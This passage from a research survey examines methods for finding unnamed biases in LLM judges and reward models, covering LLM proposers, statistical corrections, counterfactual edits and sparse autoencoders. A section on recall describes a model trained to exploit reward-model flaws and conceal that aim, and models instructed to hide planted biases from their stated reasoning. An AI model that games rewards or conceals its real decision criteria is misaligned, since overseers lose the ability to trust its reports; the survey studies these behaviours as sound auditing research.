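It is also unclear what the vectors represent. Barzdukas and colleagues name summary order as a possible confounder. A vector that favoured the second summary would appear to reduce self-preference whenever the judge's own summary came first, as it does in all three of their published examples. The vectors could also reflect uncertainty, since Roytburg and colleagues later attributed most apparent self-preference to uncertainty on hard items.

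Label experiments could provide a cleaner direction because they change only the stated author. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* does not show how judges represent authorship internally.

### Could a shared direction reveal an unnamed bias?

Researchers found all of these directions by starting from something they had already named, such as length, a reviewers' note or a vote for oneself. A direction found this way can help with a known bias in a new setting. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that directions partly carry over from one judge to another, as did Xu and colleagues. To reveal an unnamed bias, a direction would have to carry over from one bias to another.

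Some overlap between biases is almost inevitable near the end of the network. Suppose a judge's score is w · h, where h is the final activation and w is a fixed list of weights. Any edit that lowers the score by two points must change h by some d for which w · d = −2. All such edits therefore share a component along w, whether they add an insulting note or a factual error. Xu and colleagues selected pairs by their change in score and ran the swap control at layer 31 of 32, so what their directions share may partly represent "low score". They point out that the directions can't represent only the score, because then any bias's direction would have worked equally well, but the directions could still share a score component.

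A general direction would be useful only if it were present when a judge marks an answer down for a bad reason and not when the reason is good. A model may not contain such a direction, because what counts as a good reason depends on the tester's standard. A better test would build a direction from six of the biases and try it on the seventh. It would also check that the direction does not flag answers that lost as many points for real errors.

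Another approach is to look for unusual activations without specifying a bias. Xu and colleagues measured how far each activation was from those of the unaltered answers. This distance alone predicted lowered scores with an AUC of 0.71. But an unfamiliar topic could also produce an unusual activation. More importantly, this approach would miss a bias triggered by a feature that is common in ordinary answers. If the judge rewards confidence and most of the unaltered answers sound confident, the baseline already includes the effect of confidence, so it would not look unusual.

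A probe can be trained on human preferences without specifying a bias in advance. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested such probes on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark where the more polished answer is deliberately the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

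A tester could collect the cases where the probe and the verdict disagree and look for what they have in common. But the probe might rely on a surface feature outside those nine, and it would learn any bias that the human raters share with the judge. It also needs labelled examples similar to the answers under test. On JudgeBench, where length hardly predicts the correct answer, the probes agreed with the labels 54.8% of the time and the verdicts 54.5%, so their disagreements would not reliably identify the judges' mistakes.

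## Can a language model propose unnamed biases and test them?

Every test described so far began with a bias that a person had thought of. Several research groups have handed that step to a language model, which can read far more answers than a person can. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect answers and, in most versions, an evaluator's verdicts on them.
2. Have a language model, the *proposer*, suggest attributes that might influence the verdicts.
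3. Have a language model edit answers to add or remove each attribute.
4. Keep the attributes whose edits change the verdicts more than chance would.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose candidate biases and refine them over several rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model, often favours redundant spacing and made-up content. Redundant spacing is not among the twelve biases in CALM, so a model can find biases that an established list lacks.

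### Why many candidates need correction and fresh data

Suppose a language model proposes 100 attributes, none of which affects the evaluator. A tester who accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time will still keep about five of them. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of candidates, here to 0.05%, so that the risk of any false positives is at most 5%.

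The correction makes real biases harder to confirm. Suppose an evaluator passes or fails 1,000 answers, each with and without a citation. It passes 60 answers only with the citation and 30 only without it, and gives the same verdict on the rest. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the citation had no average effect, a gap this large would arise about 0.16% of the time. That is convincing evidence if citations are the only candidate bias tested, but not if they are one of 100. With 2,000 answers and the same proportions, the figure would fall below 0.001%, and the citation effect would remain significant after the correction.

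The data that suggested a candidate bias can't also confirm it. Suppose a proposer reads 30 pairs of answers and notices that the winner had more bold text in 20 of them. An irrelevant attribute would reach at least 20 out of 30 by chance about 5% of the time, so a proposer that scans 100 irrelevant attributes would find about five such patterns. All five would pass a test on the same 30 pairs, but most would fail on new ones.

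### Learning from a judge's mistakes

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, look for biases in the mistakes that a judge makes. They start from a list of seven known biases, including length and authority, and use Qwen2.5-72B as the proposer. Each round goes as follows:

1. The proposer rewrites the worse answer in each pair from RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, to reflect a randomly chosen bias from the list.
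2. The judge compares the answers and explains its verdicts.
3. Wherever the judge picked the worse answer, it explains its reasoning again in more detail, which tends to bring out further errors.
4. The proposer reads these explanations, names the bias behind each mistake and drops any that match the list.
5. For each new bias, the proposer rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of one correct and one subtly wrong answer. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.

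Up to four rounds of this process found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open judges. They include preferences for novelty, for formal language, and for practical steps where caution would be safer. Rewriting answers to reflect these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

The counts overstate the number of distinct biases. The 14 biases counted for Qwen3-8B include length bias, which was already on the starting list. They also include separate entries for elaboration, explanation, information, "educational value" and "educational" bias, all of which amount to a preference for answers that explain more.

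Lai and colleagues use different data for proposing and testing, but they keep a proposed bias if the error rate rises at all, so an edit with no average effect would pass about half the time. They kept "moral licensing", which roughly means accepting harmful instructions that come with ethical warnings, because Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%. That is a difference of two or three pairs out of 620, and the error rate on unedited pairs varied by as much between rounds. Chance can't explain the larger effects, such as the rise to 46.8% for elaboration.

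The method also lacks a neutral rewrite for comparison. The rewriting instructions require clarity, logical flow and persuasiveness as well as the bias, so any rewrite might make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Do the edits keep wrong answers wrong?

If an edit accidentally corrects a wrong answer, a judge that then chooses it has made no mistake. Lai and colleagues therefore told the proposer to keep the final answer word for word, and had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, check a sample. Before the edits, 6.6% of the supposedly wrong answers matched the correct one, and afterwards 8.5% did. This increase of about two percentage points is too small to explain the average rise in errors but larger than the effect of moral licensing.

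Length is a bigger problem. On RewardBench, the rewritten answers were about 30% longer than the originals, despite instructions to keep a similar length. The rewrites raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites to about the original length. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7% and fell back to 36.1%. Removing the extra text therefore removed most of the effect. Cutting an answer short can also damage it, so the effect independent of length is probably somewhat larger than the results for the shortened rewrites suggest.

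Lai and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. They wrote ten biased versions of each JudgeBench pair and kept the 1,341 versions on which Qwen3-32B chose the wrong answer in both orders. Human reviewers removed 163 of these (12%) because the two answers had the same outcome, leaving 1,178. We would expect this share to be higher than the 8.5% in the earlier sample, because selecting cases that a judge gets "wrong" also selects cases where the supposedly wrong answer is right.

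| Judge | Error rate on JudgeBench | Error rate on JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% |

These increases reflect question difficulty as well as bias. Qwen3-32B would have failed some of the selected questions without any edit, and questions that are hard for one judge tend to be hard for others. Running the judges on the unedited versions of the same 1,178 pairs would show how much the edits contributed.

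### Biases in hiring, loans and admissions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used stricter statistics to study how seven models decide whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3.

For each task, the researchers sorted the applications into ten groups by similarity and showed three from each group to OpenAI's o3. It proposed attributes that might matter, without seeing any decisions. Another model wrote two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. A third model discarded attributes whose two versions differed in other ways, which removed 42% of the candidates. The researchers then tested each remaining attribute on 766 to 2,500 applications, using McNemar's test with the Bonferroni correction.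 They tested in stages and dropped attributes early if significance was unlikely, which saved about a third of the cost.

The researchers were looking for biases that the models' written reasoning did not reveal, so they excluded an attribute if the reasoning cited it as a factor in more than 30% of the cases where it had changed the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast had relatively few hidden biases, partly because it openly discussed applicants' backgrounds.

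This left 52 finds, some of which are the same bias in different wording. The average effect was 3.4 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured candidates whose names or affiliations suggested that they were Black. The effects of gender and ethnicity had the same directions in the other two tasks. Researchers had already found both biases by hand in the hiring data, and the instructions told o3 to watch for protected attributes, so these finds mainly confirm that the method works. Three others were new:

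| Attribute | Task | Increase in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to speak Spanish | Hiring | QwQ-32B 4.0 |
| Flawless rather than faulty English | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.8, Gemma 3 12B 3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.1 |
| Formal rather than casual tone | Loans | Gemma 3 27B 4.4, Gemma 3 12B 3.3 |

In one example, Gemma 3 27B assessed two holiday loan requests from applicants with identical finances. It rejected the casually worded request, citing the loan's purpose, and approved the formal one, saying the applicant's finances outweighed that concern. Both explanations sound reasonable, and neither mentions tone.

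The statistical part of this method would work for evaluators. A tester would edit answers instead of applications and, for an evaluator that gives scores, compare the average scores before and after the edit. Proposing candidate biases would be harder. Loan applications contain much the same information, so 30 of them show most of what could matter, whereas 30 chatbot answers might not include a poem or a recipe. Changing an answer's wording without affecting its quality is also harder than changing an applicant's name without affecting the applicant's merits.

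The filter for stated reasons would have to be removed. LLM judges often give greater detail as the reason for choosing an answer, so the filter could discard verbosity bias. Reward models that return only a score provide no reasons to check.

### A test in both directions

*RewardExplainer* trains a small language model to explain a reward model's scores. Given two answers to the same prompt and which one scored higher, the explainer generates a list of behaviours that could account for the difference. For each behaviour, another model adds it to the lower-scored answer and removes it from the higher-scored answer. The behaviour passes only if the addition raises the first answer's score and the removal lowers the second's.

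For one pair of answers to the question "Why can cattle fly?", the suggested behaviour was answering directly before giving context. Adding a clear denial at the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct answer from the stronger one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. The behaviour passed the test, even though rewarding it is good judgment rather than bias.

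The trained explainers' suggestions passed between 38% and 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. The test measures only the direction of each change, not its size. If irrelevant edits moved scores up or down at random, they would pass in both directions a quarter of the time, so some of the suggestions probably passed by chance.

The researchers looked for biases by applying the explainer to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept behaviours that passed the test and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these down to six. The researchers illustrated the six with changes to one answer, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

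| Behaviour | What changes in the example |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The answer repeats the estimate in other words |
| Polished prestige style | "Can expect" becomes "may anticipate" |
| Contextual mirroring | The answer first restates the user's earlier figure of 68% |
| Scope broadening | The answer brings up other measures, such as precision and recall |
| Assertive decisiveness | "Can expect" becomes "should expect" |
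| Quantified uncertainty | The answer claims 80–90% confidence in the estimate |

It is debatable how many of these were unnamed. The instructions for generating explanations already listed length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts, and about a fifth of the explainer's training examples came from collections of known biases. Scope broadening and quantified uncertainty are the most likely to be new. The researchers tested each behaviour on the pair that had suggested it, so these two still need confirmation on fresh pairs.

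### Generated tests against hand-written ones

The alternative is a fixed set of tests designed by people. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides one, with software that uses a language model to write the examples for any benchmark. Some tests edit an answer in ways that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as paraphrasing it, altering its length or adding blank lines. Others make edits that should reverse the verdict, such as rewriting an acceptable answer so that it breaks the grading rules.

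None of the judges tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was reliable on all four benchmarks. Changes in layout caused the most errors on two of the three benchmarks that included them. Most tests had only ten examples, so one example can change a result by ten percentage points.

Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, argue that one set of tests can't suit every evaluator. For example, adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise a score for coverage. Their system uses Claude Opus 5 to read an evaluator's description, its code and some sample texts, then design tests for that evaluator. The model is given six general requirements, such as that a score should be robust to irrelevant changes. For a toxicity evaluator, it generated the requirement to detect insults that contain no swear words. It then added a belittling remark about a neighbourhood association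 to a neutral text, which should not lower the toxicity score.

GPT-5.2 checks whether each test fits the evaluator's purpose, whether the edited text makes the intended change, and whether the expected effect on the score applies. Ludwick and Hsiao call a test together with its examples a *test family*, and count it as validated if at least six of ten examples pass all three checks. They compared their system with the Judge Reliability Harness on evaluators of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the examples for both systems, and there was no human review.

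| Test families | SANE | Judge Reliability Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 133 | 35 |
| Fit the evaluator's purpose | 108 | 25 |
| Validated | 77 | 21 |
| Revealed a fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE produced 3.7 times as many validated families as the Harness because it proposed more tests. About 58% of its proposals passed validation, compared with 60% for the Harness, which applied the same seven tests to all five evaluators. SANE revealed faults in every evaluator, while the Harness found none in the professionalism and toxicity evaluators. A family counts as revealing a fault if even one example fails, so some of these faults may be due to random variation in scores.

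Ludwick and Hsiao also ranked 11 judge models by the share of faithfulness tests they passed, and compared this with a ranking based on human labels. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the Harness, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. SANE had an advantage because it used 165 examples to the Harness's 55, and more examples give a more stable ranking. The 0.100 correlation is also very uncertain because it is based on only 11 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7.

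The correlation of 0.852 is good evidence that the generated tests measure how well a model judges faithfulness. It is weaker evidence that they detect unnamed biases, because tests of ordinary competence, such as whether a judge notices an unsupported claim, could produce the same correlation.

### How many biases do these methods miss?

A list of confirmed biases doesn't show what share of an evaluator's biases it contains. That share is the method's *recall*:

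recall = P(bias is proposed) × P(bias is confirmed, given that it is proposed)

Arcuschin and colleagues measured the second factor by planting biases. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to approve or reject loans according to some attribute and to hide this in its reasoning. Their method detected 85% of these biases. But they picked the attributes from those o3 had already proposed, so the test doesn't measure the first factor, the share of a model's biases that o3 proposes. If o3 proposed only half of them, overall recall would be about 43%. The planted biases were also much stronger than most natural ones, because the researchers instructed the model to always follow them.

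A single run of the search can miss biases. In five runs on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues found a gender bias every time, biases for formal tone and good English four times, and an ethnic bias only twice. The search can also leave out attributes that matter as much as those it reports. The team remeasured nine attributes on the full hiring data, including five that had not counted as hidden biases. One of these five, willingness to relocate, raised acceptance by 2.2 to 3.1 points, which is at least as large as the effect of race, which had counted (2.0 to 2.3 points).

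Lai and colleagues found fewer new biases with each round, which they interpret as a sign that the search was running out of biases it could discover. How many it can discover depends on the data and the proposer as well as the judge. When they used all of another benchmark instead of a quarter of it, the number of biases they found for Mistral-7B rose from 12 to 27. For Llama-3.1-8B, they found 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B as the proposer, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B.

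Each method also tends to miss certain kinds of bias because of how it works.

| Method | Biases it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Dislikes, such as an aversion to padding, because a judge that dislikes an edit to the worse answer makes fewer errors |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Biases that the model openly gives as reasons |
| *RewardExplainer* | Biases that human raters share |
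| Ludwick and Hsiao | Influences with no apparent connection to the evaluator's purpose |

A bias can be missing from a search's results even when judges have it. Lai and colleagues started one search from a list of five social biases, including gender and racial stereotypes. The search found hardly any new social biases, which they took as some evidence that judges are largely unaffected by such biases. But their method drops proposals that match the starting list, so those five could not have counted as new finds.

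A better test of recall would have one group plant biases and another search for them without knowing what they were. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a related exercise in which four teams of people investigated a language model that the researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to hide this aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) described the exercise in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and released a replication of the model so that others can test auditing methods on it.

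The original model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, for example that they reward chocolate in recipes even where it makes no sense. *Diff Mining* (2026) recovered traces of many of these claims by comparing the model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning. Words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language, stood out. The claim about Kotlin was that reward models penalise a particular feature of its code, which an investigator could not have guessed from the name alone.

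This exercise doesn't measure the recall of the methods above, because it planted beliefs about evaluators rather than biases in an evaluator. Researchers could measure recall by training a reward model to have 52 odd preferences of this kind and counting how many each method finds.

Narrow preferences would probably be hard to find. Suppose a reward model favours chocolate in recipes, and 1% of the answers in a dataset are recipes. A random sample of 30 answers would contain a recipe only 26% of the time. Even if the proposer suggested chocolate, a test on 1,336 answers would include only about 13 recipes. If the chocolate changed seven verdicts, all in the same direction, chance would produce a result that lopsided 1.6% of the time, well above the 0.05% threshold for 100 candidates. A test on recipes alone would show whether the preference exists, but the tester would first need a reason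 to suspect that the bias involved recipes.

A proposer can also miss a bias that it shares with the judge. If both treat a confident tone as a sign of expertise, the proposer may not flag the judge's preference for confident answers. Using proposers from several developers would help with blind spots specific to one of them, but less with those that models share because they learned from similar text. People can also add their own candidate biases, as the method of Arcuschin and colleagues allows.

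Testing with odd planted preferences would probably overestimate a proposer's recall for biases it shares with the judge. Most proposers would flag a preference for chocolate in soup as odd because they don't share it. A fairer test would first establish that the proposer has a preference, such as markdown over plain prose, and then check whether it names that preference when it examines a judge that shares it.

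## Can unnamed biases be learned from an evaluator's past choices?

A language model asked to propose biases can only suggest those it detects. Statistical methods instead search a large record of an evaluator's verdicts for differences between answers that predict which one won. They can find differences that nobody suspected, but someone still has to work out what each one is.

### How a sparse autoencoder describes two answers

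An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar texts get similar lists. A widely used OpenAI model produces 1,536 numbers per text. Most of these numbers have no meaning a person could state, because each one mixes many properties of the text.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) re-expresses the list as a few active features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used one to study which answers people prefer. They subtracted the embedding of answer B from that of answer A and gave the difference, e, to the SAE:

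z = TopK(W₁e + b₁)

ê = W₂z + b₂

Here z is a list of 32 features. TopK keeps the largest values, about four per pair on average, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to bring the reconstruction ê as close as possible to e. With so few active features per pair, the SAE reconstructs e best when each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer refusing and the other helping. A positive value means that A has more of the property, and a negative value means that B does.

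The features have no names at this stage. To label one, the researchers show a language model five answer pairs for which the feature has a large value and ask how the answers differ. Another model then uses the label to predict which answer has more of the property in each of several hundred other pairs. The researchers keep the label if these predictions match the feature's values better than chance.

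Simpler methods outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at detecting a concept specified in advance, or at steering a model towards it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for listing concepts that nobody has specified, which is the task when searching for unnamed biases.

### What separates three judges from people

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) applied this method to LLM judges. They combined three collections of human preferences into 27,734 pairs of answers, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged every pair. The judges agreed with each other about 82% of the time but with people only about 70%.

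The researchers compared five ways of extracting 32 features. Some used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Others trained a neural network to predict the judge's verdicts, then extracted features from inside it. The table shows how well the 32 features predict each judge's verdicts on pairs held back for testing, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

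| Method | Features with a reliable label | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on embedding differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on embedding differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Network trained on verdicts, then PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Network trained on verdicts, then SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

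The methods that predicted verdicts best produced few features that people could name. The ordinary SAE achieved only 35% to 47% of the best method's improvement over guessing, even counting its 14 features without a reliable label. Most of what makes these verdicts predictable therefore remains unnamed, but it is not necessarily bias. The trained networks also received the prompt, so they could have learned whether an answer was relevant to it, which a judge should reward.

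For each labelled feature, Wedgwood and colleagues estimated how much an answer's chance of winning rose when it had more of that feature than its rival. These were some of the largest differences between judges and people.

| Property | How the effect differed |
|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | About 4 percentage points lower for Claude than for people |
| Fulfils a harmful or inappropriate request instead of refusing | About 6 points lower for Claude and GPT-5.1 than for people |
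| States a personal view without mentioning the limits of AI | Negative for Claude but for no other judge |
| Focuses on concrete structures and measurable processes, not flexibility or uncertainty | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
| Frames situations as personal growth, not in terms of emotions and empathy | Negative for judges and people, but at least 7 points higher for people |

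Earlier research on hand-picked biases found that LLM judges favour refusals more than people do, so the first two rows mainly confirm that the method works. They are also poor evidence that the judges are wrong, because Movva and colleagues found that voters on LMArena, one of the three collections, strongly disliked refusals and often chose an unsafe answer instead. The preferences for concreteness and empathy are better candidates for biases that researchers had not already named.

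The method can also find preferences specific to one field. In pairs of Reddit comments about academia and law, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes only about 30% of the time. On academic questions, it favoured longer and more formal comments. On legal questions, it favoured clarifying the facts over suggesting lawsuits or surveillance equipment, by about 16 points more than users did. A general list of biases would be unlikely to include this legal preference, though caution may simply be better legal advice.

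Wedgwood and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models 12 percentage points more often than people did. The feature for harmful requests was active in about 25% of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people did not, and the researchers think this probably explains some of the gap. But four of the 32 features are active for each pair, so the average feature is active in 12.5% of pairs. It is hard to say how much this feature explains without knowing how often it is active across all pairs.

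This method can't detect some biases. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't reveal a preference for something that never differs within a pair. If every answer sounds equally confident, for example, a judge's choices can't show whether it prefers confidence. The method also misses properties that the embedding doesn't capture. Redundant spacing, which some reward models favour, might barely change the embedding.

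### From a predictive feature to a tested cause

The effects in the table come from a regression:

P(A wins) = σ(α + βD + γL)

D is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and L is the difference in length. The formula adjusts only for length, so β also includes the effect of anything else that accompanies the feature. The length corrections on leaderboards have the same weakness.

In one dataset of human preferences that Movva and colleagues studied, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, sustainability appeared irrelevant to the prompts. The annotators were probably rejecting these answers because they were off topic, rather than because they opposed environmentalism.

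*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) found a similar gap between prediction and cause in two Gemma 3 models. SAE features predicted when the models would answer multiple-choice questions wrongly, but many of these features were entangled with the question's format or topic. Changing the features while the models ran corrected only a few answers.

Wedgwood and colleagues did not edit any answers, so their features are candidate causes. A counterfactual test of the concreteness feature would start by noticing that its label covers two properties, concrete advice and a lack of uncertainty. Suppose a user asks how to make friends in a new city. A tester could write four versions of one answer:

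| | No statement of uncertainty | With a statement of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Join a club that meets every week | The same, plus "this won't suit everyone" |
| Flexible | Stay open to chances to meet people | The same, plus "this won't suit everyone" |

The judge would compare each version with the same rival answer, in both orders. If it favours the concrete versions with and without the added sentence, concreteness is a cause. If only the added sentence affects its choices, the judge penalises uncertainty and the label is misleading. If neither affects its choices, the original association came from something else, such as the topics on which people write concrete answers.

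The tester could again use McNemar's test. With 18 labelled features, the Bonferroni correction sets a threshold of 0.28%, which is easier to meet than the 0.05% for 100 candidates. The tester should also show the same versions to people, since concrete advice may in fact be more useful. If people do not share the evaluator's preference, that is evidence of a bias, provided the rewrites are otherwise equally good.

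The test also needs answers that weren't used to find the feature. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the data, although this leaves less of it for each step.

### Are the features stable and the labels accurate?

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that when SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on the internal activations of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

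The other 70% may still capture real differences between answers. Suppose answers differ in formality and detail. One SAE might learn a feature for each, while another learns "formal and detailed" and "formal but brief". Both describe the same differences, but a tester would get different labels and run different edits. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this when they trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that rarely reappeared had little individual effect on the model's predictions, but as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in every run.

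Those unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and word fragments. A tester who keeps only stable features might therefore discard some of the best candidates for style bias. Testing the unstable ones as a group may be safer.

More training data makes features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE, the share of closely matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. But the small-sample SAEs already reconstructed activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction does not show that the individual features would reappear.

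An SAE with only 32 features could be more stable than these much larger ones, but the evidence is mixed. Movva and colleagues trained theirs twice on the same dataset and found that features from one run generally had close counterparts in the other. They found the same when they used a different embedding model. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports difficulty replicating their features with every embedding model and setting tested. Many of its features overlapped so much that they received nearly identical labels.

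A label can also pass the usual check and still describe a feature poorly. Movva and colleagues test each label on 300 pairs and correct for testing 32 features, so a label passes if the correlation between the guesses and the feature's values is about 0.18. A correlation of that size accounts for about 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33, which accounts for about 11%. Movva and colleagues treat labels as a starting point and recommend reading examples with a range of feature values.

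*SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an existing method had labelled as third-person singular verbs, but that actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. An edit based on the wrong label would have changed verbs throughout an answer and probably shown no effect. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) notes that one label can fit many features, even if each feature has a single clear meaning.

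With thousands of features, chance becomes a problem too. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed it with *knockoffs*, artificial copies that have the same correlations as the real features but no information of their own about the outcome. A regression receives the real features and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its copy|

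An irrelevant feature should lose to its copy as often as it wins, so the number of copies that win by a wide margin indicates how many features that win by the same margin are false discoveries.

Enkhbayar used this method to find features of a small language model that predicted whether a film review was positive. It selected 129 of 512 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a feature can also miss the threshold because its signal is weak. The guarantee on false discoveries assumes the feature values follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when a feature is zero for most texts.

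In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) instead limits the chance of making more than a chosen number of false discoveries among thousands of features. Carlson also writes new labels for each dataset, because ready-made ones usually describe new data poorly. A tester could use either method on a judge's verdicts, but neither would show that a selected feature causes the verdict, since the feature may only correlate with the cause.

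### A discrepancy without a name

Researchers sometimes detect a difference between judges and people without finding any property that explains it. Contreras (2026) found such a difference while studying whether language models describe their own behaviour accurately, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

Each of the 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items about its own behaviour, repeating each item 30 times. Contreras derived five traits from the answers. The models also responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, which gave 2,500 responses. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated these responses on the five traits, but none rated responses from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people rated a sample of 300 of the responses. The table gives the correlations between the questionnaire results,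 the AI ratings and the human ratings across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-reports and judges | Self-reports and people | Judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | 0.14 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | −0.11 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Responsiveness roughly means adapting to the user, structuring answers and engaging with the question, as a good assistant does. Models that described themselves as responsive in questionnaires got higher responsiveness ratings from the judges, but barely higher ones from people. The judges never saw the questionnaires, so if the pattern is real, something in the responses must influence them more than it influences people.

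Contreras tested three obvious explanations: length, markdown formatting and enthusiasm, measured by exclamation marks. Adjusting for all three strengthened the link between self-reports and judges from 0.53 to 0.67, so these measures do not capture what the judges respond to. The link between self-reports and people rose to 0.30, which could still be due to chance.

The discrepancy could also be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five traits. For verbosity and boldness, self-reports agreed more with people than with judges. Noise in the human ratings also weakens any correlation with them, but correcting for it raises the 0.18 only to 0.26.

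A further check allows for that noise. If self-reports, judges and people all measured the same quality, each with its own independent errors, then

r(self-reports, people) ≥ r(self-reports, judges) × r(judges, people)

The right-hand side is 0.32, and the observed value is lower, at 0.18. But with only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.07, which includes zero, so the three sources may measure the same quality. Contreras describes the pattern as suggestive but not established.

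If this shared preference is real, using more judges would not expose it, because the judges would agree with each other. One possible source is training that gives models a common idea of how a good assistant sounds, which could shape both how they describe themselves and what they reward. This is a guess, and it doesn't identify which property of the text triggers the preference.

Contreras mentions an experiment that could narrow the search by paraphrasing all the responses into one style before judges and people rate them. If the judges' ratings then stopped following the self-reports, style would probably explain the link, and a tester could vary one element of style at a time. If the ratings still followed the self-reports, the tester would have to look at the content. An SAE could suggest candidates in either case, but it would need human ratings of far more than 300 responses.

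## Does training on counterfactual examples remove biases it did not target?

Retraining an evaluator on counterfactual pairs that display a confirmed bias usually weakens that bias, but there is less evidence about the effect on other biases. Two methods improved results on attributes not named in training, though their developers tested only a narrow range. Few researchers have checked whether suppressing one bias strengthens another, but there are signs that it can.

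### What a training pair teaches

*Counterfactual data augmentation* adds counterfactual pairs to an evaluator's training data. Suppose a user asks why bread rises, and a rater prefers answer A, "Yeast releases gas, which the dough traps", to answer B, "The heat of the oven makes it swell". A language model rewrites B with needless jargon as "Thermal input induces volumetric expansion". The new training pair also labels A as better than the rewritten B.

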